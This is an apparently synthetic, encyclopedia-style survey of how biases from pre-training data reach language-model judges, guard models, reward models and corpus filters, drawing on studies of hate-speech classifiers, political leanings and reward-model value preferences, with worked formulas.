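# Biases that language-model judges and filters inherit from pre-training

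## Language models as judges and filters

A language-model judge is a large language model that assesses text. It may score an answer out of ten, pick the better of two summaries, or label a chat message safe or unsafe. Developers turned to such judges because human experts are slow and costly, while older automatic measures mostly count the words that a text shares with a reference and so miss much of what makes an answer good or bad. Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, write the practice as a formula:

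*E* ← *P*(*x* ⊕ *C*)

Here *x* is the item being judged, *C* is its context (usually a prompt with the criteria), and *P* is the language model, which generates the verdict *E* word by word. Whoever runs the judge supplies *x* and *C*. Everything else that shapes the verdict comes from *P*, which was trained mostly on text unrelated to judging.

### How a judge is made

Training begins with pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, describe the stages for Olmo 3, a model whose developers published its training data. The developers used about 90% of the pre-training computation on a broad, lightly filtered collection of web documents and the rest on a smaller, cleaner one. In post-training, they trained the model on example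 dialogues, then on pairs of answers in which one was preferable to the other. The main pre-training collection takes up 4.05 terabytes, about a thousand times as much as the dialogues (3 gigabytes) and answer pairs (810 megabytes) combined.

A trained model can become a judge through a prompt alone. For *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) needed a judge to rate short moral comments that other models had written on web documents. Six of the researchers wrote 120 reviews of 83 comments. They then revised the prompt of Kimi K2.5, an openly available Chinese model, about 50 times, until its decisions to accept or reject a comment matched theirs in about 80% of cases. This did not change Kimi's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so any biases from pre-training remained in them.

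The alternative is to train the model further for the task. *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark for reasoning models, covers 18 judges trained this way. One of them, YuFeng-XGuard-8B, is the general-purpose model Qwen3-8B trained on 2.8 million more examples.

### Four jobs

Grading is the most visible use of language-model judges. Minder and colleagues used their Kimi judge to compare four candidate models on the same 5,000 documents, then picked the highest-scoring one to write comments on 51.4 million documents. People act on these scores, and they can look at the cases behind a score before they trust it.

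A reward model scores answers, and a training algorithm uses those scores to make another model more likely to give high-scoring answers. Usually nobody checks the individual scores. If the reward model gives "Love" the top score as an answer to a question about the greatest thing in the world, the other model becomes more likely to answer "Love".

Guard models screen the text that passes between a deployed system and its users. The *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) models, for instance, check both prompts and responses, and the surrounding software can block what they flag.

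The fourth job, filtering a corpus, comes before any of this and selects the documents a future model will learn from. According to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a small classifier selected the web pages for OLMo 2, an earlier relative of Olmo 3, by keeping the top 10% by quality from a collection that had already gone through simpler filters. Such classifiers are often far smaller than a chatbot, but they may have learned from labels supplied by a large model. In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o label three million web pages and trained a small filter, HarmFormer, on a selection of them. Most of HarmFormer's false alarms were pages that only report a hateful or violent incident, and GPT-4o had trouble with the same kind of page. A small filter can therefore pick up a large model's mistakes without sharing any of its weights.

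### What the training text contains

Mendu and colleagues also measured how much harmful material those three million pages held. A third came from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and the rest from C4 and FineWeb, two corpora that others had made by cleaning Common Crawl. They called a page toxic if it promoted a harm, and kept a separate label for pages that only discuss one, such as news reports or medical advice. These are the shares of toxic pages (one page can count under several harms):

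| Harm | Common Crawl | C4 | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate and violence | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Ideological harm, including disinformation | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Sexual | 2.2% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Illegal activity | 0.8% | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| Self-inflicted harm | 0.9% | 0.4% | 1.6% |
| Any harm | 4.1% | 2.1% | 3.9% |

Cleaning removed much of the pornography but little of the other harmful content. C4's filter removed every document that contained a word from a list of obscenities, but a page of false health advice may contain none of them. The share of ideological harm even rose, perhaps partly because quality filters also discard shopping sites, which raises the share of everything else.

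Other ways of cleaning have gaps of their own, which Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024), in *Toxicity of the Commons*, survey. Lists of banned web addresses mainly catch pornography. Classifiers do badly on text unlike their training examples: one that had learned from the modern web gave historical documents higher toxicity scores when they contained many capital letters or words like "army". Nor is there a settled line for a filter to follow. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026), two annotators decided separately which of 500 sentences to remove from a corpus. They agreed on 85%, but their Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 1 is perfect, was only 0.46. It follows that chance alone would have made them agree on about 72%. The sample deliberately included many sentences on which automatic filters disagree, so ordinary text would probably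 divide people less. (A later section takes up the audits of corpus filters.)

All these percentages depend on the tool used to measure them. Minder and colleagues ran a safety classifier over a large sample of Dolma 3, the corpus of Olmo 3, and it flagged documents making up 5.5% of the text as harmful. They then had Claude Opus 4.6 relabel 975 documents from the classifier's most severe class. Only 2.7% kept that rating, and 61% were relabeled as benign, including safety data sheets and source code. The audit covered only flagged documents, so it doesn't measure how much harmful text the classifier missed. A few percent is a fair estimate of the harmful share, but only to an order of magnitude.

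Slanted text is harder to define, and no filter in common use targets it. Ceron and colleagues classified 3.84% of sampled Dolma 3 documents as left-leaning and 2.17% as right-leaning. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) searched FineWeb and its multilingual counterpart for state media, which includes both the BBC and Russia's RT. In English, state media supplied 0.19% of pages in the latest 2025 crawl. Government-controlled outlets supplied 93% of those pages, up from 39% in 2013, partly because independent broadcasters had begun to block web crawlers. In Uyghur, state media supplied 17.8% of all pages.

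Counting state media by web address probably misses a lot of it, since other sites reprint official copy. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues instead compared the wording of documents. They found that 1.64% of the Chinese-language part of CulturaX, another web corpus, matched media that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the rate reached 24%. An average over a whole corpus can therefore be a poor guide to the text a model learned a particular subject from.

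### Recall, false alarms and blind spots

A judge's recall is the share of faulty or harmful items that it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of sound items that it flags. On seven sets of test prompts, the smallest HaloGuard model has a recall of 90.5% and a false-alarm rate of 4.3%. If those rates held in everyday use and 100 of every 10,000 prompts were harmful, the model would flag about 90 harmful prompts and about 426 harmless ones, so more than four in five of its flags would be wrong.

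Developers can usually miss fewer targets by accepting more false alarms, or the reverse, and the right balance depends on the job. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes an experiment that needed a corpus with almost no negative portrayals of AI. The researchers accepted many false alarms, flagged 9.3% of the pre-training data, and replaced the flagged documents with others. A guard model needs a lower false-alarm rate, because blocking one in eleven harmless requests would soon annoy its users.

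A judge can have high accuracy but low recall. If 95 of 100 answers are sound, a judge that approves all of them is right 95% of the time but catches none of the five flawed answers, so its recall for flawed answers is zero. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* that Google, for this reason, advises developers to correct for chance when they compare a judge with human experts. The Kimi judge agreed with its reviewers 80% of the time, but its chance-corrected agreement (kappa) was about 0.55.

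A judge has a blind spot when it systematically misses one kind of fault. *ExpGuard* (2026), a study of guard models in specialised fields, gives a clear example. When set to flag 1% of harmless responses, the guard model Aegis-Guard-D caught 53.2% of harmful legal responses, 30.8% of financial ones and 18.1% of medical ones. When set to flag 5% of harmless responses, it caught 76.3% of the harmful legal responses and 77.7% of the financial ones, but only 54.3% of the medical ones. At the 1% setting, the model did slightly better on harmful medical prompts than on legal ones, so its weakness was in medical responses, which an overall average would have hidden.

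### Where a blind spot comes from

A language-model judge can miss something because of what its base model learned in pre-training, what it learned in post-training, or the input and instructions it was given for the task. Only the effects of pre-training count as inherited here.

The influence of the base model is easiest to see when everything else stays the same. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) compare two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data. For the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", the model built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to forms of "Love", and the one built on Meta's Llama to forms of "Freedom". A base model can be post-trained before a judge is built on it, so this comparison alone doesn't show that the difference comes from pre-training.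 But Christian and colleagues found a matching difference between versions of Gemma and Llama that had only been pre-trained.

Post-training can leave gaps that do not come from the base model. HateBERT, a small model for detecting abusive language, caught 29% of the toxic pages in a test by Mendu and colleagues that covered all five harms in the table above. After further training on pages labelled for those harms, it caught 78%. GPT-4o labelled the test pages, so the second figure partly measures how well HateBERT had learned to agree with GPT-4o. Even so, HateBERT could learn to recognise most of what it had been missing.

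A judge's accuracy also depends on its prompt. GPT-4o labelled web pages using a prompt that gave it a recall of 79% on pages that human experts had labelled. With the same prompt, Gemini 2 Flash reached 55%, Gemma 2 27B 23%, and a version of DeepSeek's R1 3%. Mendu and colleagues explain that they had tuned the prompt for GPT-4o, so R1's low score is not good evidence that it cannot recognise toxic text. A guard that receives only the opening of a long page will also miss any fault that comes later.

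One cannot tell from a bad verdict alone which of these causes produced it. *TRACE* reports that guard models built on Qwen generally detect unsafe content better than guards of similar size built on Llama, Mistral or Gemma. But the guards also differ in their later training, so the base model may not explain the gap. For example, two guards built on the same base, Qwen3-8B, were trained on 1.19 million and 2.8 million examples.

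Pre-training can also give a model a political slant. Waight and colleagues gave a Llama 2 model additional pre-training on Chinese state-coordinated media. After as few as 6,400 documents, its answers to Chinese prompts were more favourable to the government than the original model's nearly 80% of the time. But *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* notes that Chinese regulations also require companies to restrict politically sensitive content in their models. If a judge passes a flattering account of the Chinese government, the cause could be its pre-training data, a restriction its developer added, or a prompt that didn't mention political slant. Telling these causes apart requires changing one while holding the others fixed.

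Pre-training can shape a judge's verdicts in three ways. It gives the model values and associations, such as the pull towards "Love" or "Freedom". It also leads the model to assign a higher likelihood to text that resembles its corpus, and a judge may score such text higher regardless of quality. Finally, it determines what the model knows. Li, Dong and colleagues (2024) note in *LLMs-as-Judges* that judges without a reference answer do poorly in fields where the model lacks the relevant knowledge. False beliefs could do more damage, because a judge that has learned a myth may mark down text that corrects it. When Mendu and colleagues gave a Gemma model the start of a passage on microwave ovens, it wrote of their "negative effects on food and health". The claim was available to the model, though it may only have been imitating the kind of page where such passages appear.

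Inherited biases matter more when a judge and the model it inspects learned from similar text. Ceron and colleagues found that Olmo 3 and SmolLM3, which come from separate developers, share seven training datasets. They also compared three models whose corpora barely overlap and found very similar stances on eight policy issues in those corpora. Models trained on such similar text may also make correlated errors, getting the same items wrong more often than their separate error rates would predict. A judge may therefore miss errors that it shares with the model it inspects.

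## How leanings in training text reach classifiers and reward models

Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, tested whether the political leaning of pre-training text carries over into a classifier's decisions. They gave extra pre-training to four copies of RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019 that learns by filling in missing words. One copy received left-leaning news, one right-leaning news, one posts from left-leaning Reddit forums, and one posts from right-leaning Reddit forums. They then fine-tuned the original and the four copies to detect hate speech and misinformation, using the same labelled examples and training settings for each. Apart from chance variation between runs, any difference between the finished classifiers came from the added text.

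### Left and right text in the same model

To test whether text that is not overtly hateful can bias a classifier, the researchers used only established media sources. They also removed any text that a hate-speech detector flagged, to avoid creating hateful models. The detector was itself a fine-tuned RoBERTa, so it may have left in some of the hate speech that RoBERTa tends to miss.

Feng and colleagues used the political compass test to check whether the extra text had changed the models' leanings. The test is a questionnaire of 62 statements that places a person on a social and an economic scale, each from −10 to 10. They gave RoBERTa each statement followed by "I ___ with this statement", and compared the probability of words like "agree" and "endorse" in the gap with that of words like "disagree" and "refute". Training on left-leaning Reddit posts moved RoBERTa's social score from 2.97,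 on the conservative side, to −3.03, on the liberal side. Most other shifts were small, and longer training on more partisan text did not push the scores to the extremes.

The next table gives each classifier's balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracy on the two classes (hateful and harmless, or false and true), so guessing would score 50. The two hate-speech columns come from two versions of one dataset. The misinformation column comes from statements that the fact-checking site PolitiFact rated.

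| Classifier | Hate speech (by identity) | Hate speech (by demographic) | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original RoBERTa | 88.74 | 90.26 | 88.80 |
| With left-leaning news | 88.75 | 90.19 | 88.61 |
| With left-leaning Reddit | 88.78 | 89.95 | 87.84 |
| With right-leaning news | 88.45 | 89.30 | 86.51 |
| With right-leaning Reddit | 88.34 | 89.87 | 86.01 |
| The four partisan models combined | 90.21 | 91.84 | 90.88 |

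No single corpus changed the overall hate speech score by more than a point, but right-leaning Reddit posts lowered the misinformation score by 2.8 points. That is about 165 more mistakes on a test set of 5,911 statements.

Politics may not explain all of that loss. Reddit posts are very different from the statements that PolitiFact checks, and left-leaning posts also lowered the score, by about one point. Feng and colleagues collected nonpartisan news and Reddit posts but did not build classifiers from them, so the fairest comparison is between left- and right-leaning text of the same kind. On misinformation, the model trained on right-leaning news scored 2.1 points below the one trained on left-leaning news, and the gap for Reddit posts was 1.8 points. The similarity of the two gaps suggests that the leaning of the text mattered, although left and right outlets also differ in their topics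 and style.

### Whom the classifiers protected

An overall score can stay the same while mistakes move from one group to another. These are some of the scores for hate speech by the group it targets:

| Target | Left news | Left Reddit | Right news | Right Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 89.93 | 89.84 | 88.81 | 88.03 |
| LGBTQ+ people | 90.19 | 89.96 | 88.91 | 88.43 |
| Women | 86.81 | 87.42 | 86.44 | 86.03 |
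| Christians | 87.82 | 87.65 | 89.62 | 87.65 |
| Men | 85.63 | 86.20 | 86.93 | 83.69 |
| White people | 86.22 | 85.13 | 86.35 | 86.86 |

Both left-trained models were better than both right-trained ones at detecting hate speech against Black people and LGBTQ+ people, by one to two points. Both right-trained models were better at detecting it against white people. Feng and colleagues conclude that right-leaning models tend to do better on dominant groups, but the results for hate speech against men only partly support this, because the model trained on right-leaning news scored best and the one trained on right-leaning Reddit scored worst.

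All four models also scored two to three points lower at recognising hateful posts about women than those about Black people. The political leaning of the training text changed either score by less than that. The cause of the gap must be something the four models had in common, which could be RoBERTa's original pre-training, the labelled examples, or hateful posts about women that were harder to recognise.

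Both left-trained models flagged a post that attacked people for "supporting race mixing", while both right-trained models passed it. Only the right-trained models flagged a joke that accused priests of abusing children, which the dataset labels as hate against Christians. The original RoBERTa had also missed that joke, so training on right-leaning text corrected a mistake. Feng and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations, so the cases don't show how often such reversals happen.

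For misinformation, the researchers report that models were stricter with outlets from the other side. This is true for CNN, where the right-trained models scored 89.19 and 90.81 and the left-trained ones 87.57 and 84.86. For Fox News, the result depends on the kind of training text. The model trained on left-leaning news scored higher than the one trained on right-leaning news (93.10 against 88.51), but the model trained on left-leaning Reddit text scored lower than the one trained on right-leaning Reddit text (89.66 against 91.95). Some of these gaps are also based on very few items. The percentages for the *Washington Examiner* are consistent with a sample of 28, in which case the seven-point gap between the two news-trained models is a difference of two items.

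Feng and colleagues then combined the four partisan models into an ensemble, a group of models that gives a joint verdict. It scored higher than the best single model on all three tests, and on misinformation it reached 90.88, about two points above the original RoBERTa. If models with different leanings make different mistakes, the rest of the group can correct some of them. But pooling several classifiers usually helps even when their politics are the same, because it evens out random errors, so the mix of leanings may deserve only part of the credit. (Panels of judges come up again in a later section.)

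The differences in this experiment are modest, and RoBERTa is tiny by current standards. Still, the experiment shows that text can change a classifier's decisions without being overtly hateful. A filter that removes only hateful documents would have left all of this text in the corpus.

### Current models as moderators

Many platforms now use chatbots or commercial moderation services for the work that models like RoBERTa used to do. *Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) compared seven such systems on the same set of sentences. Of these, 958,500 were hateful. Each hateful sentence began with "all" or "some", named one of 125 groups and added a hateful phrase, and most also encouraged exclusion or violence. Every group appeared in the same 7,668 hateful sentences. Another 378,750 sentences were positive or neutral.

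The average score for the hateful sentences, on a scale from 0 to 1, ranged from 0.514 for Google's Perspective API to 0.943 for Mistral's moderation service. These averages are hard to compare, because one system's score may measure confidence and another's the severity of the hate. Comparing a single system's scores for different groups is more informative. OpenAI's moderation service gave an average of 0.814 to hateful sentences about Christians and 0.417 to the same sentences about "woke people". GPT-4o, from the same company, gave 0.588 and 0.464, and Mistral's service gave 0.970 and 0.943.

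Such a gap may reflect a service's definition of hate speech rather than an inherited bias. Many definitions cover religion but not political opinion, and a service that follows one of them should score the two groups differently. The contrast between OpenAI's two products also shows that systems from one developer can apply different standards.

The systems also disagreed about positive sentences. Mistral's service gave scores above 0.99 to positive sentences about members of the Ku Klux Klan, while OpenAI's gave them about 0.03. When a positive sentence contained a slur against Black people, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave scores between 0.855 and 0.998, and OpenAI's service gave scores between 0.018 and 0.142. Either approach is defensible. A slur may be harmful in any context, but a system that reacts to the word alone will also flag people who quote it or use it about themselves.

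Fasching and Lelkes asked the chatbots for a yes-or-no verdict as well as a score, and found that the score at which "no" became "yes" varied by group. Each of the two moderation services used a single cut-off for all groups, about 0.63 at Mistral and 0.40 at OpenAI. But their scores varied by group, so equally hateful sentences could still fall on different sides of the cut-off.

Fasching and Lelkes measured disagreement, and newer models have since replaced most of those they tested. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (September 2026), Wang and Song measured errors using HateCheck, a set of test sentences with human-validated labels. They filled each of 421 sentence templates with seven groups in turn. All four models had a balanced accuracy above 0.95 on the full test set, which would normally be enough to approve them for use.

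Two of them nevertheless missed hate against women more often than the same hate against other groups, by 8.3 percentage points for Hy4 Preview and 4.4 for DeepSeek Flash. Hy4 missed 30 of the 325 hateful templates (9%) when they were about women, compared with about 1% for the other groups. Harder examples might explain the gap in the RoBERTa experiment, but they cannot explain this one, because the sentences were identical apart from the group named.

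The models also had to explain their verdicts. Hy4 described "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike of one individual, but described the same sentence with "trans people" in place of "women" as hatred of a group. Wang and Song found this kind of contrast in 22 of Hy4's 30 missed templates. A model's stated reason may not be what produced its verdict, but Hy4's reasons at least follow a consistent pattern.

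The prompt might have been the cause, since it didn't say which groups count as protected. Wang and Song therefore added HateCheck's own definition, which lists sex. The excess for women fell to 6.7 points for Hy4 and 2.6 for DeepSeek, but neither drop was statistically distinguishable from zero. The definition doesn't mention immigration status, and Hy4's excess for immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points. In some cases its output included a note that immigrants were not on the list. The definition therefore increased the excess for immigrants without clearly reducing the excess for women, which probably comes from the model's weights.

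It is unclear whether pre-training caused the gap in detecting hateful text about women. Wang and Song did not trace the cause, but they note that researchers found a similar gap in classifiers in 2021, which would fit a common source such as web text. The fourth model they tested, MiniMax M3.1 Flash, missed only two of the hateful templates about women, so the gap is avoidable. All four models come from Chinese developers, and the test was in English.

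Post-training and prompts can also produce differences that look inherited from pre-training. In *Confident, Calibrated, or Complicit*, Selvaganapathy and Nasim (2026) compared heavily safety-trained models with "uncensored" ones that had little safety training. The safety-trained models classified 69.0% of hate-speech examples correctly, and the uncensored models 64.1%. When the researchers gave the models political personas, the uncensored ones changed their verdicts more readily. The models differed in other ways too, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of safety training.

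*Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025) reports that a persona alone can make a moderation model partisan. Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3.1-70B became more sensitive to hate against the left when given a left-leaning persona, and to hate against the right when given a right-leaning one. Feng and colleagues found a similar effect, but here the models' weights did not change. The models must still have learned in pre-training what left-leaning and right-leaning people tend to find hateful, and the prompt can affect which of these views shapes a verdict.

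### Scoring every one-word answer

Hate-speech classifiers can be checked against labels, but there is no correct answer to what the greatest thing ever is. A reward model still has to score the answers, and those scores can reveal its leanings. Christian and colleagues used exhaustive token search, which relies on this idea, to find the "Love" and "Freedom" answers described in the previous section. A token is a word or part of a word, and a model's vocabulary is the full list of tokens it can handle. The researchers attach each token in the vocabulary to the question as its answer, run the reward model, and sort the tokens by score. Because they try every token, the first on the list is certain to be the model's highest-scoring one-token answer.

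The result from a single question might be a fluke, so the researchers wrote 54 versions of the question, half asking for the best, greatest or "most good" thing and half for the worst. They tested ten reward models from the upper part of RewardBench, a public ranking. Four were built on Gemma 2 and six on Llama 3. Running ten models on a whole vocabulary 54 times would have taken too much computing, so for this test they scored only words from two dictionaries that psychologists use to measure values in text. One dictionary sorts words into agency, the pursuit of a person's own goals (such as "success" and "capability"), and communion, relationships with others (such as "love" and "friends").

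When the question was about the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. Both differences reversed when the question was about the worst thing, so it is unlikely that the models simply give certain words high scores whatever the question.

The averages lay about 0.4 standard deviations apart (Cohen's *d* of 0.40 to 0.43), so the two families overlap a great deal. If their scores followed bell curves, a random draw from the higher family would beat a random draw from the lower one about 61% of the time. Even the Llama-based models had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens, with averages of 3.7 and 2.3. The Gemma-based models had five communion words and no agency words.

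The second dictionary covers five moral themes, and its results are less clear. For care, the difference between the families reversed between best and worst, as it had for agency and communion. For authority, loyalty and sanctity it did not: the family that ranked these words higher as the best thing also ranked them higher as the worst. This looks more like a general pull towards certain words than like a value. (The next section deals with judges that favour familiar text.)

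Among the ten models, three of the four Gemma-based ones have 27 billion parameters, while none of the Llama-based ones has more than 8 billion. Size could therefore account for part of any difference between the families. Christian and colleagues next looked for the source of the difference in the base models, comparing two of similar size.

Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B showed the same pattern as the reward models in the probabilities they assigned to 82 agency and communion nouns as answers to the same questions. The pattern appeared in both the post-trained and the solely pre-trained versions, which is the most direct evidence that the difference begins in pre-training.

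### Calculating a reward from two models

A base model's probabilities and a reward model's scores are not obviously comparable, but Christian and colleagues connect them through the mathematics of training with a reward.

Let π₁(*y*|*x*) be the probability that a model gives answer *y* to prompt *x* before training, and let *r*(*x*, *y*) be the reward for that answer. Training looks for a new model π that earns a high reward but stays close to the old one. It maximises

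Σ π(*y*|*x*) · [ *r*(*x*, *y*) − β log( π(*y*|*x*) / π₁(*y*|*x*) ) ]

where the sum runs over all possible answers. The first part is the average reward. The second is a penalty for moving away from π₁, and β sets its strength. Now define a model π₂ that multiplies each old probability by a factor that grows with the reward:

π₂(*y*|*x*) = π₁(*y*|*x*) · exp( *r*(*x*, *y*) / β ) / *Z*(*x*)

*Z*(*x*) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving this equation for *r* and putting the result into the first expression turns that expression into

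β log *Z*(*x*) − β Σ π(*y*|*x*) · log( π(*y*|*x*) / π₂(*y*|*x*) )

The remaining sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far π is from π₂. It is zero when the two are equal and positive otherwise, so π₂ is the best possible result of the training. The same equation, solved for *r*, gives the implicit reward:

*r*(*x*, *y*) = *c*(*x*) + β log( π₂(*y*|*x*) / π₁(*y*|*x*) )

Here *c*(*x*) stands for β log *Z*(*x*), which is the same for every answer to a given prompt and so doesn't affect their order. (In their formula for the trained model, Christian and colleagues use β for the inverse of this quantity.)

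The formula works for any two models that give every answer a nonzero probability, even if neither was trained from the other. With Gemma as π₁ and Llama as π₂, it gives the reward that would have turned Gemma into Llama. This reward describes the difference between the two models without explaining how it arose.

Suppose that Gemma answers "Freedom" with probability 0.10 and Llama with probability 0.50 (invented numbers). The ratio is 5, and its natural logarithm is 1.61. With β set to 1, the implicit reward for "Freedom" is *c*(*x*) + 1.61.

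Now take a meaningless token that has a probability of 0.000000000001 in Gemma and 0.00000001 in Llama. The ratio is 10,000 and its logarithm 9.21, so this token would rank far above "Freedom", although neither model would ever write it. Christian and colleagues solve this problem by multiplying the logarithm by the average of the two probabilities. If *p* is Gemma's probability and *q* is Llama's, the weighted score is

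½ (*p* + *q*) · (log *q* − log *p*)

For "Freedom", the average probability is 0.30, so its score is 0.30 × 1.61 = 0.48. For the meaningless token, the average is about 0.000000005, which reduces its score to almost zero.

To test the weighting, the researchers trained a version of Gemma to answer such questions with ten words about authority, like "obedience" and "duty". They then tried eight ways of calculating the score to see which best recovered those words. The weighted score and one other did best. They chose the weighted score because swapping the two models reverses the ranking and changes nothing else.

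With the real probabilities of the two small chat models, "Freedom" came first among 85,517 shared tokens, with a score of 0.504, and "Love" came second to last, with −0.386. A pair of asterisks, which chatbots use for bold text, came last, so the method picks up formatting habits as well as values. Fragments like "Un" and "Har" were also near the top and may be the beginnings of longer words. "Har" could start "Harmony", a communion word, and "Friend" was sixth on Llama's side. The contrast between agency and communion is clear at the two ends of the list, but a single token can be an ambiguous part of an answer.

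Christian and colleagues repeated the calculation for 21 pairs of Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in every pair, and the gap generally grew with model size. These results show how widespread the difference is, but they cannot show when it arose because all of the models had been through post-training.

### How much the reward training changes

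People collect preference data to teach a reward model what they value. Christian and colleagues tested whether enough of this data overrides the leanings a reward model inherits from its base model. They trained reward models from the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, using the same data and settings for both.

The data consist of pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. Under the standard method, named after Bradley and Terry, the reward model turns the difference between its two scores into a probability that the first answer is the better one:

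*P*(*a* beats *b*) = 1 / (1 + exp( *r*(*b*) − *r*(*a*) ))

Training raises this probability for the answers marked as better. It only compares two answers to the same prompt, and few of these pairs are likely to set "freedom" against "love". That may be why some of the base model's leaning survives, though Christian and colleagues say the exact mechanism is still unknown.

The gap between the two models was widest at the start of training. It narrowed over the first four copies of each model, saved every 1,000 steps, and stayed roughly constant from about a third of the way through. While the gap narrowed, each model moved towards the other. The Gemma-based model raised its scores for agency words like "choice" and lowered them for communion words like "neighbors". The Llama-based model raised its scores for "families" and "marriages" and lowered them for "accuracy" and "decision".

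The amount of data mattered more than its source. The researchers used 77,000 pairs from a collection called Skywork and between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs from another, Unified Feedback. It took roughly 100,000 pairs to mitigate the difference between Gemma and Llama. A third base model, Qwen2.5-3B, leaned even more towards communion than Gemma did, and it still differed from the others after 100,000 pairs. On the Skywork data, its preference for communion seemed, if anything, to grow during training.

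Another team's reward models also showed a large gap after training on more than 630,000 pairs. But that team deliberately preserved the base model's ability to generate text, which could have preserved its leanings too. Christian and colleagues used LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Training all the weights might remove more of the difference. The figure of 100,000 pairs is therefore specific to two small base models, one training method and one pair of values.

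The effect of these leanings on a chatbot trained with the reward model depends on β. According to the formula for π₂, training multiplies the odds of "Freedom" over "Love" by exp(*d*/β), where *d* is the difference between their rewards. If *d* is 0.5 larger under one reward model than under another, the resulting odds are 1.6 times as large when β is 1, and 148 times as large when β is 0.1. Most of the results above are ranks, which don't show how far apart the scores are, so we can't tell from them how strongly a chatbot would lean.

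The chatbot also starts from its own base model, and the penalty keeps it close to that model. A leaning from pre-training can therefore enter twice, through the chatbot's weights and through the reward. A developer who builds the chatbot and the reward model on the same model family would get the same leaning from both.

### From the base model to its text

Comparing two reward models that differ only in their base model shows that the base model matters, but it doesn't isolate the effect of training text, because Gemma and Llama also have different vocabularies, architectures and training recipes. Christian and colleagues did not identify the documents responsible, or even the kind of document.

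When a model's training data is published, researchers can examine it directly. Ceron and colleagues compared the political stances in several open corpora with those of models trained on them and found a strong correlation, which was already present in most of the base models and persisted through post-training. This is consistent with models taking their leanings from text, but a correlation across a few models with similar corpora is weak evidence for it. Waight and colleagues provide better evidence because they changed the training text of a Llama model in an experiment with Chinese state media. However, they measured how the model answered questions, not how it judged other people's answers.

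Feng and colleagues come closest to tracing the whole path from training text to a classifier's verdict. Their method resembles how developers build some judges, since a developer may train a general model further on text from a specialized field before turning it into a classifier. But Feng and colleagues added the partisan text at the end of pre-training, when it may have an unusually strong influence. The same articles might have less effect if they were scattered through trillions of words of other material.

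The experiment also does not show the effect of a single harmful document. The researchers changed whole corpora at a time, and they had removed the overtly hateful posts beforehand. Dividing the loss of 2.8 points by the number of Reddit posts would not give the effect of each one, because a thousand posts that repeat a claim may do far more, or far less, than a thousand times the harm of one. A later section describes experiments that address this more directly by removing harmful documents before training.

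The studies also differ in what they count as a bias. A classifier that passes a hateful post makes a mistake by the standard of its labels, and the mistake may harm someone. A reward model that prefers "Love" to "Freedom" has not made a mistake. People disagree about such things too, and a judge with no preference between them would be hard to build. The preference becomes a problem when it affects scores on questions where it should not matter, for example if the reward model marks down sound advice to leave a family business because the advice puts independence first. Christian and colleagues tested one-word answers, so it is less certain whether the preference carries over to the long answers that reward models usually score. In earlier work, they searched for high-scoring answers of several tokens and found similar patterns, which they call preliminary evidence.

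A developer who chooses a reward model by its benchmark results would learn little about the leanings it inherited from pre-training. All ten models in the study ranked in the top 40 on RewardBench, and the models ranked third and eleventh came from different families.

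## Why judges favour familiar text

The bias towards "Love" or "Freedom" concerns an answer's content. A base model can also affect how a judge scores the wording, because every language model predicts some phrasings more easily than others.

### Likelihood and perplexity

A language model gives a probability to every token that could come next in a text. The likelihood of the text is the product of the probabilities it gave to the tokens that did come next. Suppose a model reads "The soup was too hot to eat" and gives the last four words probabilities of 0.2, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.25 (invented numbers, with each word counted as one token). The likelihood of those four words is

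0.2 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.01

Extra words lower the likelihood, so comparing texts of different lengths requires an average. Perplexity provides one:

perplexity = exp( −(1/*n*) · Σ log *p*ᵢ )

Here *n* is the number of tokens and *p*ᵢ is the probability of each. For "too hot to eat", the average logarithm is −1.15 and the perplexity is 3.2. The model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 3.2 equally likely words each time. In Scots, the same ending is "ower het tae eat". If the model gives those words probabilities of 0.001, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.25, the perplexity rises to 17.8, although the meaning is the same.

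Very short texts can look less familiar than they are. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) had models write short stories, one of which was the single word "Silence". Its perplexity was almost 500 when they scored it alone, because a model cannot predict how a text will begin. They therefore put the writing prompt before each story when scoring it.

### From predictable to good

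Pre-training lowers a model's perplexity on wording that is common in the corpus. The familiarity hypothesis is that a model judging two equally good answers would therefore give the higher score to the one it would be more likely to write itself.

Some preference for predictable text is reasonable, since garbled sentences have high perplexity and people dislike them too. But predictability is a poor measure of quality. Nik Khah and Bahreini cite earlier work in which the quality of generated text fell when its likelihood was very high or very low. A judge is biased only if low perplexity affects its verdicts more than it affects people's verdicts on the same texts.

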